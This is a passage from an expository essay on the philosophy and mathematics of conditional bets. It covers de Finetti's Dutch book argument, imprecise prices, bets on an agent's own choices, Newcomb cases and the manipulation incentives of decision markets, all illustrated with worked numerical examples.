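In the example the three states have credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose the agent becomes much less confident that E will happen, and the credences change to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95. The fair price is still 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6. The agent has no reason to pay less for the ticket, even though they are now almost certain that it will be void, because buying and not buying still have equal payoffs if E does not happen.

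Ignoring a state is different from thinking it unlikely, since the agent can ignore a state it fully expects because nothing is at stake there. This holds only for bets with a refund. The fair price of an ordinary ticket on "A and E" falls from 0.30 to 0.03 when E becomes less likely, because the buyer loses her money if E fails.

An agent that confused the two tickets might pay 0.60 for the ordinary one. If it also sold a ticket on E for its fair price of 0.50, it would lose 0.10 if A and E both happened, 1.10 if E happened without A, and 0.10 if E did not happen. This is a Dutch book, and it arises because the agent ignored a state in which it could lose money.

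The probability of E still affects how much a good price is worth. If the agent can buy the conditional ticket at 0.50, its expected gain is 0.10 × P(E), which is 0.05 when P(E) is 0.5 and 0.005 when P(E) is 0.05. A non-refundable fee of 0.01 for placing the bet would be worth paying in the first case but not in the second.

A conditional bet is also easy to confuse with a bet on the sentence "if E then A". Logicians often read this sentence as the material conditional, which is false only when E is true and A is false. A ticket on the material conditional therefore pays 1 when E does not happen, whereas a conditional ticket returns the stake.

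| Ticket | A and E | E without A | No E | Fair price if P(E) = 0.5 | Fair price if P(E) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A given E | 1 | 0 | refund | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "A and E" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Material conditional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The price of the material conditional exceeds the conditional price by P(no E) × (1 − q), where q is the fair conditional price. The two are equal only if E is certain or A is certain given E. When E is improbable, a bet on almost any material conditional with E as its antecedent is likely to win. With P(E) = 0.05, "if E then A" is worth 0.98 and "if E then not A" is worth 0.97, although the conditional prices are 0.60 and 0.40. The material conditional prices are therefore a poor guide to how likely A is if E happens.

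De Finetti built this difference into a logic with three truth values. Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* reports that de Finetti treated a conditional as true when the corresponding bet wins, false when it loses, and "null" or "void" when E does not happen. He kept material implication as a separate connective.

The agent also sets the conditional price now, without knowing whether E will happen. De Finetti's chapter *Conditional Prevision and Probability* stresses that every probability evaluation depends on the information the agent has at the time. All the bets in the three-row argument are made at one time, so the argument does not settle the updating question of whether the agent should still price A at 0.6 after learning that E has happened.

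### Many prices at once

An agent may not have a single fair price for a ticket. It might pay at most 0.55, sell for no less than 0.65, and prefer not to trade at prices in between. *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* (Nau, 2011) gives a version of de Finetti's theorem for agents who state only what they would pay. A conditional lower price is what an agent is willing to pay for an asset when the deal is void unless the condition occurs. Selling prices need no separate treatment, because selling a ticket on A given E for 0.65 has the same results as buying one on not-A given E for 0.35.

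In Nau's example, an asset pays 6, 3 and 5 in three states, and the condition covers only the first two. An agent that will pay 4 for the asset under this condition accepts a bet that gains 2 in the first state, loses 1 in the second and is void in the third. This makes sense if the agent thinks the first state is at least half as likely as the second. We can infer that belief from the price, but not how likely the agent thinks the third state is.

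The theorem is that a set of conditional lower prices is coherent if and only if some assignment of probabilities to the states gives every bet an expected value of at least zero. This means that, for each bet, either the condition has probability zero or the asset's expected value given the condition is at least the price.

If such an assignment exists, every combination of the bets has an expected value of at least zero, so no combination can lose in every state. The proof of the converse uses a result from linear programming to show that if no assignment suits all the bets, the bookmaker can find amounts of them that together lose in every state.

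The agent in the worked example would buy or sell tickets on E at 0.5 and on "A and E" at 0.3, which fixes P(E) at 0.5 and P(A and E) at 0.3. Its price of 0.7 for A given E would require P(A and E) to be at least 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so no probability assignment is consistent with all three prices.

An agent that buys tickets for less than it sells them could pay 0.7 for the conditional bet without being incoherent. Suppose it buys tickets on E at 0.40 and sells them at 0.50, and buys tickets on "A and E" at 0.30 and sells them at 0.36. Probabilities of 0.40 for E and 0.30 for "A and E" fit all of these prices and give a ratio of 0.75. The highest ratio the prices permit is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, so the agent would be exposed to a sure loss only if it were willing to pay more than 0.9 for the conditional bet. A gap between buying and selling prices makes it easier for an agent to avoid a sure loss,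 but it also makes the agent's prices less informative.

### Conditions with probability zero

The theorem makes an exception for conditions of probability zero, so it allows some absurd prices. Suppose an agent will buy a ticket on A given E for 0.65 and sell one for 0.55, and has no other prices. A bookmaker who makes both trades with the agent gains 0.10 if E happens, whether or not A does. If E does not happen, both tickets are void and nobody gains. This is only a weak Dutch book, and the prices fit an agent whose credence in E is zero, so they count as coherent.

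Nau also gives a stricter test, ex post coherence, which applies to one state at a time. An agent passes it for a given state if no combination of its bets loses in that state without gaining in another. This requires probabilities that make all the bets acceptable and are above zero for that state. The agent that buys at 0.65 and sells at 0.55 fails the test in every state in which E happens.

De Finetti's theory instead counts the gains and losses from a set of conditional bets only in states where at least one of the conditions occurs, as *Bruno de Finetti's encounter with martingales* (Regazzini and Spizzichino, 2011) explains. The only condition in the example is E, so the states without E do not count, and a loss of 0.10 throughout E is enough for a Dutch book. The rule does not require P(E) to be above zero, so it applies even to the conditional prices of an agent who is certain that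 E will not happen.

Regazzini and Spizzichino also state which prices pass this test when the agent is willing to trade in both directions and the conditions come from successively finer divisions of the possibilities. The prices given any one condition must obey the probability axioms, and a ticket on something that the condition guarantees must cost 1. The prices must also satisfy the product rule, which for a single condition E is

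P(A and E) = P(A given E) × P(E).

This is the ratio formula without the division. If P(E) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the conditional price is, so the rule does not constrain that price. The other two requirements still apply. An agent that is certain E will not happen may price A given E at 0.6 or 0.1, but it must then price not-A given E at 0.4 or 0.9, respectively.

The worked Dutch book leads to the same conclusion. The sure loss was the error in the price multiplied by P(E), so it shrinks as E becomes less likely. When P(E) is zero, there is no sure loss, and trades in ordinary tickets cannot correct a conditional price.

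Such prices can still be reasonable. If the pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere on a circle, a ticket on "due north, given that it stops due north or due south" seems worth 0.5, even though both points have probability zero and the ratio is 0 / 0. De Finetti's theory allows this price directly. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose axioms are the standard basis of probability theory, held that probabilities conditional on a single isolated hypothesis of probability zero were inadmissible. In his theory, they make sense only relative to a whole family of conditions.

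If exactly one of finitely many conditions must hold, the ordinary price of A must be a weighted average of its prices given each condition. An agent that prices A at 0.6 given each condition must therefore price it at 0.6 outright. Kolmogorov's theory extends this result to infinitely many conditions, but de Finetti's does not. Someone who accepts de Finetti's theory should therefore be careful about inferring an outright price of 0.6 from a price of 0.6 given each of infinitely many conditions.

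### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation needs an agent that will take either side of any bet at its stated price. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, give the rules under which de Finetti assumed this. The person who names the prices must price every ticket, accept any number of trades, let the other party decide who buys and who sells, and use only small sums. De Finetti made the trades compulsory because someone who could refuse them might name prices that did not reflect their real opinions. Nau's lower prices relax the requirement to take either side, since the agent commits only to buying.

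The bets are limited to small sums because a large loss may hurt more than an equal gain helps. But Ramsey noticed that very small sums also cause problems, because people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

Small stakes also do not help if money is worth more to the agent in some states than in others. Suppose the agent's credence in A given E is 0.6, but A would ruin its business, so that each unit of money would be worth twice as much to it if A happened. The ticket then works as insurance, and its fair price is (0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75, so an observer who read the price as the agent's credence would be wrong. Nau shows that this distortion remains however small the bet is, provided the agent already has a lot at risk. The agent is still not open to a Dutch book, because its prices for ordinary tickets shift in the same way and the ratio formula still holds among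 them.

This problem affects conditional tickets less than ordinary ones. If money is worth twice as much whenever E happens, whether or not A does, the price of the ticket on E rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and that of the ticket on "A and E" from 0.30 to 0.40, but the conditional price stays at 0.60. Only differences in the value of money among the states where E happens can distort the conditional price.

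The refund must also leave the buyer exactly where she started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Rowbottom (2007) that buying and selling a bet are not mirror images, because the buyer pays at once and collects later. For conditional tickets the delay does further damage. Suppose settlement takes a year and the buyer could have earned 5% interest on her money. A void ticket then costs her the interest, so she has something at stake after all, and the fair price q satisfies

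P(A and E) + q × P(no E) = 1.05 × q.

With P(E) = 0.5 and P(A and E) = 0.3, the price falls from 0.60 to about 0.55. With P(E) = 0.05 and P(A and E) = 0.03, it falls from 0.60 to 0.30, because the bettor would almost certainly get her stake back without interest. For long-dated bets on unlikely conditions, a price quoted without interest on the refund can therefore be a very misleading guide to the probability of A given E.

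Both parties must agree beforehand on how they will find out what happened. Flaminio and colleagues point out that de Finetti counted something as an event only if the parties had fixed the circumstances that would verify or disprove it. In a conditional bet, the parties must do this for the condition as well as for A. Otherwise, the bettor could claim a refund on a ticket that the bookmaker considers lost.

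The agent must also value a package of bets at the sum of its parts, which the bettor who needed to keep her bus fare did not do. The derivation compares the conditional ticket with two ordinary tickets held together, but the agent's credences determine only what each ordinary ticket is worth alone. An agent could therefore refuse the package even if she agreed with everyone else about how likely A and E are.

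Finally, all of the calculations use the same values of P(E) and P(A and E) whether or not the agent holds the conditional ticket. That is reasonable for a spectator, whose ticket has no effect on the horses. But if the steward has money on Juniper, she might run a race that she would otherwise have called off. She would still lose 0.05 in every state if she made the three trades in the Dutch book, but she may have good reason to refuse one of them, since buying the conditional ticket can change what the other two are worth.

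## Pricing when the bettor's own choice matters

A steward who has bet on Juniper may be able to influence the result of the race or whether the condition of her bet is met. The condition may also be her own action; for example, her ticket may be void unless she waters the track. Each of these powers has a different effect on what her price measures.

### Changing the outcome

Suppose the race is certain to take place. The steward's credence that Juniper wins is 0.5 if the track is dry and 0.7 if she waters it, and watering costs her 1. Without a bet, she has no reason to water the track, so her credence that Juniper wins is 0.5.

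A bookmaker now offers her a ticket that pays 10 if Juniper wins. If she holds it, watering raises its expected payout from 5 to 7, which is more than the 1 that watering costs. So she will water the track, and the ticket is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to her. Her betting quotient is 0.6, although her credence was 0.5 before the offer and will be 0.7 once she has bought the ticket. If the ticket paid only 4, watering would add 0.8 to the expected payout, less than its cost, so she would not water. She would then pay at most 2 for the ticket, and her quotient of 0.5 would match her original credence.

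In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz trace failures of this kind to a difference between the agent's credence in A and its credence that A would hold if someone offered it the bet.

The steward will also sell the ticket for as little as 5, because if she has to pay out on a win for Juniper she will leave the track dry. Her willingness to buy at 6 and sell at 5 does not show that she is incoherent, because she would accept either trade alone but not both. A bookmaker who made both trades would be certain to gain 1, but once she has sold a ticket, buying one back only cancels the sale. She would then have no reason to water the track, so the second ticket is worth 5 to her and she will refuse to pay 6.

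### Voiding the bet

Now suppose the steward cannot affect how Juniper runs but can call off the race. She considers a ticket on Juniper at price q, void if there is no race. If r is the probability that the race takes place, and her credence in Juniper given a race is 0.5, the ticket's expected net result is r × (0.5 − q). This is zero at q = 0.50 for every value of r, so control over the condition does not by itself distort a conditional price. If she buys the ticket at 0.40, she has an extra reason to let the race go ahead, but the fair price is still 0.50.

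The price does change if she will learn something about the horses' chances before she decides. Suppose the ground is equally likely to be firm or soft, and Juniper wins with probability 0.7 on firm ground and 0.3 on soft. Without a ticket the steward would run the race on either, which gives the average of 0.5. With a ticket, she can call off the race when the ground is soft. If calling it off costs her 0.10, the highest price she will pay satisfies

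0.5 × (0.7 − q) − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0,

so q = 0.60. The price measures Juniper's chances in the races that she would allow while holding the ticket, less the cost of cancelling the others. A bookmaker who sold her the ticket at 0.50 would lose on average, because the races that took place would be the ones that favoured Juniper.

Control over the condition also undermines the derivation of the ratio formula, which built the conditional ticket out of ordinary tickets on E and on "A and E". When the steward decides whether E happens, a ticket on E pays her for letting it happen, so its price no longer measures P(E). The conditional price may still measure her credence in A given E. Ramsey wrote, in a passage quoted in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019), that an agent can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p, when p is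 something the agent is deciding.

### Betting on one's own act

Suppose an agent is about to go home and, judging by its habits, has credence 0.3 that it will walk. Walking costs it 2 more than taking the bus. A bookmaker offers it, for 6, a ticket that pays 10 if it walks. An observer who multiplied 10 by 0.3 would value the ticket at 3, but the agent gladly pays 6:

| | Walk | Take the bus |
|---|---|---|
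| Buy the ticket for 6 | 10 − 6 − 2 = +2 | −6 |
| Do not buy | −2 | 0 |

The agent buys the ticket and walks, and is better off by 2 than if it had taken the bus without a ticket. The quotient of 0.6 does not measure its earlier credence of 0.3. The agent would have paid up to 8 for this ticket, a quotient of 0.8. It would pay up to 98 for a ticket that paid 100, a quotient of 0.98, and up to 2 for one that paid 4, a quotient of 0.5. Each of these maximum prices is the payout minus 2, because walking without a ticket is worse for the agent than taking the bus by 2.

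Wolfgang Spohn drew attention to this in 1977. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's reasoning as a rule. Let G be the net gain from a winning bet on act a, which is the payout minus the price. An agent choosing between a and b should take the bet if EU(a) + G is greater than EU(b). The agent going home should therefore take the bet, since −2 + 4 is greater than 0. If the ticket cost 0.60 and paid 1, the gain would be only 0.40 and the agent would refuse, although the quotient would again be 0.6. So no single quotient separates the bets the agent will accept from those it will refuse.

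Rabinowicz notes that this assumes the agent is sure it would perform the best act. If the agent were only 90% sure that it would walk after buying the ticket, its highest price would fall from 8 to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The price would then depend partly on a credence about walking, but the relevant one is the agent's 0.9 credence that it would walk if it had bought the ticket.

Liu and Price give the general form of the problem. In Ramsey's theory, an observer infers an agent's credences from the gambles it accepts. Liu and Price compare these gambles to a bank of switches that the agent can set as it likes. A gamble on the position of one switch just adds a reward for setting that switch a certain way. The agent's response may reveal how much it wants the reward, but not its earlier credence that it would set the switch that way.

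A bet can concern the agent's act without mentioning it. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that the agent will not raise its arm now.

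| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | 10 | −1 |
| Keep it down | 1 | −10 |

Raising the arm pays 9 more whether P is true or false, and the agent cannot influence what happened yesterday, so standard CDT favours raising it. But P is true exactly when the arm stays down, so the agent is certain to lose 1 if it raises its arm and to gain 1 if it does not. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep its arm down. He proposes following EDT on the assumption that facts outside the agent's influence determine its act, following CDT on the opposite assumption, and weighting the two results by the agent's credence in each assumption. Whether or not that proposal is right, the price of a ticket on P is no more informative than the price of the walking ticket, because an agent that buys it can be certain of winning if it keeps its arm down.

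### Can an agent predict what it is deciding?

Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi drew the stronger conclusion that an agent should have no credences about the options it is choosing between. Neither objects to credences about choices the agent will make later. At noon the agent may have credence 0.3 that it will walk home at six, but at six, while it is deciding, it should no longer have any credence about whether it will walk.

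The argument from betting assumes that having a credence just is having a betting quotient, so an agent without a quotient for walking has no credence about walking. Its critics reject this assumption. James Joyce replies that the bets show only that such credences are "difficult to measure", and Rabinowicz concludes that the link between credences and betting is looser than people had thought. The steward's case supports them. Her price of 0.6 for Juniper matched none of her credences, yet she plainly had a credence of 0.5 before the offer. A distorted price therefore doesn't show that the agent has no credence.

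Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that agents should not have credences about their own options. Suppose an agent strictly prefers *a* to *b* and is offered a ticket that pays 1 if it does *a*. It can buy or refuse the ticket with either act. At any price up to 1, doing *a* with the ticket is at least as good as doing *a* without it, so the fair quotient for *a* is 1. If this quotient is a credence, the agent is already certain that it will do *a*. Levi holds that an act the agent is certain it will not perform is not a real option, so only *a* would remain and the agent would have no alternatives to which the theory of rational choice could apply. He considers credences about options useless for deliberation, but not incoherent.

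The same method produces a strange result for the agent going home. It prefers the bus, so it would pay up to 10 for a ticket that pays 10 if it takes the bus, which gives a quotient of 1. But it would also pay up to 8 for the corresponding ticket on walking. The two options are exclusive, so quotients of 1 and 0.8 cannot both be credences. Levi's argument is explicitly conditional on treating the quotient as a credence, and this result is a good reason not to. His other premise is also doubtful, because a diner may be certain that she will not order a glass of petrol even though the restaurant offers it and she could drink it.

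The claim that such credences are useless does not depend on betting. Spohn and Levi point out that an agent should not count the fact that it will probably do something as a reason to do it. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks an agent needs these credences to understand its decisions as causes of its acts. There is also a more direct use for them when a predictor is involved. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that contain the same amount of money. Both hold $100 if a very reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 if the forecast was Righty. If the agent treats the forecast as certain to be right, CDT values either box at

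100 × P(takes Lefty) + 10 × P(takes Righty).

The agent cannot work this out without credences about its own choice. In this example the two boxes are always equally good under CDT, but in others the credences determine which option is better. Levi accepts the consequence and denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem when it requires such credences. His uselessness argument can therefore persuade only people willing to give up that problem.

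Hájek objects that the ban spreads to other beliefs. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence about going to Iraq, he can have none about whether his wife will worry. Under the ban, these credences also vanish when he starts deliberating and return when he stops, and the usual rule for learning from evidence doesn't explain either change.

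Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps like these are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident at lunch that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden, thinking over new evidence. Reporting her credence as still 75% would be misleading, but she does not yet have a new one. This is a fair answer to the complaint about vanishing credences, but it is less convincing as a full parallel, because Marple could still name a price for a ticket that pays if the butler did it, and buying the ticket would not affect whether he did.

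Much of the remaining dispute may be about words. In Joyce's account, an agent becomes more confident that it will choose an act as the act comes to look better, and this belief helps make itself true. For Ramsey, the same rising inclination is an intention forming, and the belief comes only afterwards. Liu and Price argue that both views share a more important idea, that an agent deciding what to do may set aside evidence about what it is likely to do.

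Pricing depends little on whether an agent can have credences about which option she will choose while she is still deciding. Both sides of that dispute accept that the price of a ticket on one of those options does not measure a credence in the usual way, and both can accept credences about what would follow from each option. Rabinowicz points out that EDT can compare options using only the credences about what would follow.

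### A bet that is void unless the agent takes one box

In a Newcomb case, let the predictor be 90% accurate whichever choice the agent makes, and let the agent, some time before choosing, have credence 0.5 that it will take the opaque box alone. The box is full if the predictor forecast that choice. The agent's credences are:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
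| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

An ordinary ticket that pays 1 if the box is full is worth 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. If the ticket is void unless the agent takes one box, it is worth 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

If the agent's credence in taking one box falls to 0.2, the ordinary ticket is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, but the conditional ticket is still worth 0.90. Conversely, anyone who knows the predictor's accuracy and sees the agent price the ordinary ticket at 0.26 can infer that the agent's credence in taking one box is 0.2. The ticket's price therefore seems to measure this credence, which bets on the act itself could not do, because a small ticket on the box does not directly reward either choice. Anyone who rejects credences about one's own choice would have to say that the deliberating agent has no price for the ordinary ticket either.

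The 0.90 measures how strongly one-boxing indicates that the box is full, not how much one-boxing would help to fill it. Gallow's two boxes show how much these can differ. A ticket on "the boxes hold $100" is worth almost 1 if it is void unless the agent takes Lefty, and almost nothing if it is void unless the agent takes Righty. But taking Lefty instead of Righty never adds money to the boxes. Gallow describes the agent as controlling its rational credence about the money but not the money itself.

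An agent that follows CDT can accept the price of 0.90 when it bets beforehand. Gallow stresses that CDT is a theory of what makes acts worth choosing and does not require unusual beliefs. But if the agent's credence that the box is full is still 0.5 when it chooses, it will use that credence to evaluate both acts, including what the ticket would pay if it took one box. The gap between 0.90 and 0.50 does not by itself settle whether a bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss.

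The example also works only if the agent is unsure what it will do. If it is certain it will take both boxes, the condition has probability zero. The agent can still name a price of 0.90 because it trusts the predictor, but the ordinary tickets no longer determine that price.

### When the stakes are small enough

A natural way to stop bets from changing behaviour is to make them small. Suppose an agent does not know at noon whether the evening will be dry or wet. It has credence 0.3 that the evening will be dry, in which case it will prefer walking by 5. If the evening is wet, it will prefer the bus by 5. A ticket that pays 1 if the agent walks cannot change its choice in either case, so the ticket is worth 0.30 and the betting quotient matches the agent's credence that it will walk.

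A ticket that pays 10 would make the agent walk on a wet evening too, for a gain of 10 − 5 = 5. The ticket is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.50, so the quotient is 0.65. In general, a set of bets is small enough not to change the agent's choice if the most it could add to the value of one act relative to another is less than the margin by which the agent prefers the act it would choose without the bets.

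So no fixed payout is small enough in every case to leave the agent's choice unchanged. If the agent prefers the bus by only 0.1 on a wet evening, a ticket that pays 1 will make it walk. The ticket is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, more than three times the agent's original credence. With a payout of 0.05, the agent would still take the bus on a wet evening, and the quotient would return to 0.3. But if walking and the bus are exactly tied on a wet evening, and the agent would otherwise have taken the bus, any positive payout will make it walk and the quotient will be 1.

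A near tie distorts the betting quotient less if it is unlikely. Suppose the margin in favour of the bus on a wet evening is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A ticket that pays 1 then has a quotient of 0.335, and one that pays 0.1 has a quotient of 0.3035, so the error shrinks with the stake. Someone who relies on small stakes therefore needs some idea of how likely a near tie is.

*Deliberation and pragmatic belief* considers the possibility that quotients also vary with the stakes because the strength of the belief itself depends on what is at stake. It suggests describing such a belief by a set of fair betting quotients instead of a single one. The walking tickets do not require this. Even if the agent forms its beliefs in the ordinary way, its quotient changes because it knows that a larger prize will make it walk.

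In the Newcomb case, a ticket that pays £1 is small relative to the stakes under both rules, since taking both boxes is better by £1,000 under CDT and taking one box is better by far more under EDT. Larger prizes can change the price of a bet even on something the agent cannot influence. Fusco argues in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that learning about the prizes can rationally change an agent's credences about its own acts, and through them its credences about the states. If a large prize for one-boxing raised the agent's credence in that choice from 0.2 to 0.5, its price for a ticket on "the box is full" would rise from 0.26 to 0.50, although the contents of the box had not changed. The price conditional on one-boxing would stay at 0.90.

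### An unfair bet made of fair parts

An agent can also go wrong by using an ordinary price where it needs a conditional one. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) illustrates this with the Pet Bet. An animal shelter will send a new owner two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. The owner and a friend bet $100 on Tim's species. Bets on "cat" and "dog" are both fair, each with an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. The friend proposes that the owner must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog.

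The arrangement consists of a bet on "Tim is a dog" that is void unless Tom is a cat, and a bet on "Tim is a cat" that is void unless Tom is a dog. The owner is certain to lose $100, because brothers belong to the same species. Tom's species selects the bet and is also evidence about who will win it. Averaging the values of the two bets (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0), as the friend might do to defend the arrangement, ignores this. The fair price for either conditional ticket is zero, so an agent that pays the ordinary price of half the payout for both is open to a Dutch book.

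Averaging the bets' expected values works when the event that selects the bet is independent of the result. In Plommer's example, a coin decides which of two boxers someone must back. One bet has an expected value of −1.6 and the other has an expected value of 2. Because the coin toss is independent of the fight, the combination is worth 0.5 × (−1.6) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.2.

The same distinction matters when an agent lets a random device make its choice. Plommer describes a game show with two opaque boxes, A and B. The host foresees which box the contestant will open and puts $100 in the other one. Opening A also earns the contestant $10. If p is the contestant's credence that the money is in A, then under CDT the value of opening A is 100p + 10 and the value of opening B is 100 × (1 − p). A contestant who decides on A expects the money to be in B, and one who decides on B expects it to be in A.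 A choice is ratifiable if it is still best according to CDT once the agent is sure of making it, so neither choice here is ratifiable.

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace proposed that agents in such cases should choose at random with suitable probabilities. If the contestant opens A with probability 0.55, her credence that the money is in A is 0.45, and each box has an expected value of $55. The random choice therefore also has an expected value of $55, so she seems to have no reason to regret it.

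Plommer replies that this depends on what the host can foresee. Suppose the host foresees only the device's probabilities, and puts the money in A with probability 0.45 when they are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The average is then correct and the random choice is ratifiable. But if the host foresees which box the device will select, the money is always in the other box, so the contestant gets $10 if the device selects A and nothing if it selects B. The random choice is then worth 0.55 × $10 = $5.50, even though each box on its own is worth $55. As in the Pet Bet, whatever selects the bet also indicates that it will lose. Plommer shows that no other probabilities help, because opening one of the boxes for certain always has a higher expected value under CDT than randomising.

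One objection is that nothing could be correlated with the result of a genuinely random device. Plommer considers this objection in the case of Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.05 if he does not. Under Arntzenius's method, Paul should press with probability 1/22, and doing so has a value of 0. If pressing remains evidence of psychopathy when Paul randomises, the true value is about −4.3. If Paul used a die to decide, it is hard to see how the result could be evidence about his mental health. But then, as Plommer points out, the case no longer fits the original description, in which Paul's act is evidence about whether he is a psychopath.

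A bettor whose choice is made by a random device has to ask whether the result is independent of the states that determine the payoffs. If the agent in the Newcomb case chose by tossing a coin whose result the predictor could not foresee, the choice would carry no information about whether the box was full. An unconditional ticket on "the box is full" would then have the same price as one that is void if the agent takes both boxes.

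## Letting conditional bets decide what is done

In most of the examples so far, the bettor also made the decision. In a decision market, traders bet on what will happen under each of several options, and someone else uses the prices to choose one. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea on 25 April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). He combined two older observations, that speculative markets are good at pooling what many people know and that information is valuable mainly when it helps with a particular decision. He calls the arrangement futarchy when a government or another organisation uses it to choose policies.

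Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers, A or B, and wants a project finished on time. Her decision market works like this:

1. She opens a market in tickets that pay 1 if A finishes on time and are void unless she hires A. She opens a second market of the same kind for B.
2. People who know the developers buy and sell tickets until a closing time.
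3. The manager applies a decision rule, such as hiring whichever developer has the higher price.
4. Anyone with tickets on the other developer gets a refund. The remaining tickets pay 1 or 0 when the deadline arrives.

The refunds need no special bookkeeping. In *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk, Hanson splits a dollar into one ticket that pays $1 if the United States moves troops and another that pays $1 if it does not. He then splits each ticket according to whether there is a war. If a ticket on "war and troops move" trades for 0.2 of a ticket on "troops move", the price of war given the troop movement is 0.2. This is de Finetti's construction again, with tickets on the condition as the currency.

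### A trader who gains by misleading the manager

Suppose the prices are 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, and an expert believes the right figures are 0.70 and 0.80. She can profit by buying underpriced tickets on A, but only if the manager hires A. If she trades honestly, the manager hires B and the tickets on A are void. So she sells tickets on B until their price falls below 0.70. The manager then hires A, the developer who is less likely to finish on time. The expert's sales of B tickets are void and cost her nothing, and her tickets on A count.

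To calculate the incentive exactly, we can replace the tickets with a scoring rule, which is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the result. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecaster's expected payment is highest only when she reports her true credence. Let the manager pay 10,000 times the reduction in squared error. If the expert moves the forecast for A from 0.60 to 0.70, she receives

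- 10,000 × (0.40² − 0.30²) = 700 if A finishes on time, and
- 10,000 × (0.60² − 0.70²) = −1,300 if A is late.

By her own credences, this is worth 0.7 × 700 − 0.3 × 1,300 = 100 if the manager hires A. If she reports honestly on both developers, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she reports 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B, the manager hires A and she expects to earn 100. The scoring rule is strictly proper for each forecast taken separately, but the expert can choose which forecast the manager scores.

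Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. According to Chen and colleagues, they proved that if the manager always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule for a decision market makes honest reporting every forecaster's best strategy. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) restates the result in terms of manipulation, saying that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may gain by getting a worse option chosen.

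Chen and colleagues extend the result to every decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance. In their proof, the manager will certainly not hire A, and two experts disagree only about A. Since nobody will observe how A would have done, a given report would earn both experts the same expected payment. It therefore can't be strictly best for each of them to report her own opinion.

### Giving every option a chance

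Their remedy has two parts. The manager chooses at random, so that every option has some chance, and she divides each payment by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose she hires the developer with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the expert reports 0.65 for B when she believes 0.80, her expected loss on that forecast is 10,000 × 0.15² = 225 if the manager hires B. Her expected payments are:

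| Manager's rule | Honest report | B misreported as 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the higher forecast | 0 | 100 |
| Choose 0.9 / 0.1, ordinary payments | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 225 = 67.5 |
| Choose 0.9 / 0.1, payments divided by the chance | 0.1 × (100 / 0.1) = 100 | 0.9 × (100 / 0.9) − 0.1 × (225 / 0.1) = −125 |

Randomising alone does not remove the expert's reason to lie. The scaling cancels out the chance of each option, so she earns what she would if the manager could hire both developers and score both forecasts, and she no longer gains by influencing the choice.

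The manager has to make much larger payments in return. If she happens to hire A, the honest expert now receives 7,000 if A is on time and owes 13,000 if A is late. If A's chance of being hired were 0.01, these sums would be 70,000 and 130,000. Chen and colleagues show that the manager's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of choosing any option approaches zero. With a budget of 7,000, she could afford the expert's correction only if A's chance of being hired were at least 0.1. At 0.1, she would also hire the wrong developer one time in ten, which reduces the probability of finishing on time from 0.80 to 0.79.

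That last reduction is small, but it depends on a promise that is hard to believe. Once the market has closed, the manager would rather ignore the random device and hire B. If traders expect her to do so, the first row of the table applies again. Chen and colleagues admit that their manager's commitment is "simply not credible behavior". They also assume that traders don't mind risk and have no outside interest in the decision, and they guarantee honesty only for each report taken separately. A trader who returns later might still mislead the others first and profit from their mistakes. The large payments are easier to deal with. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the risk to a third party.

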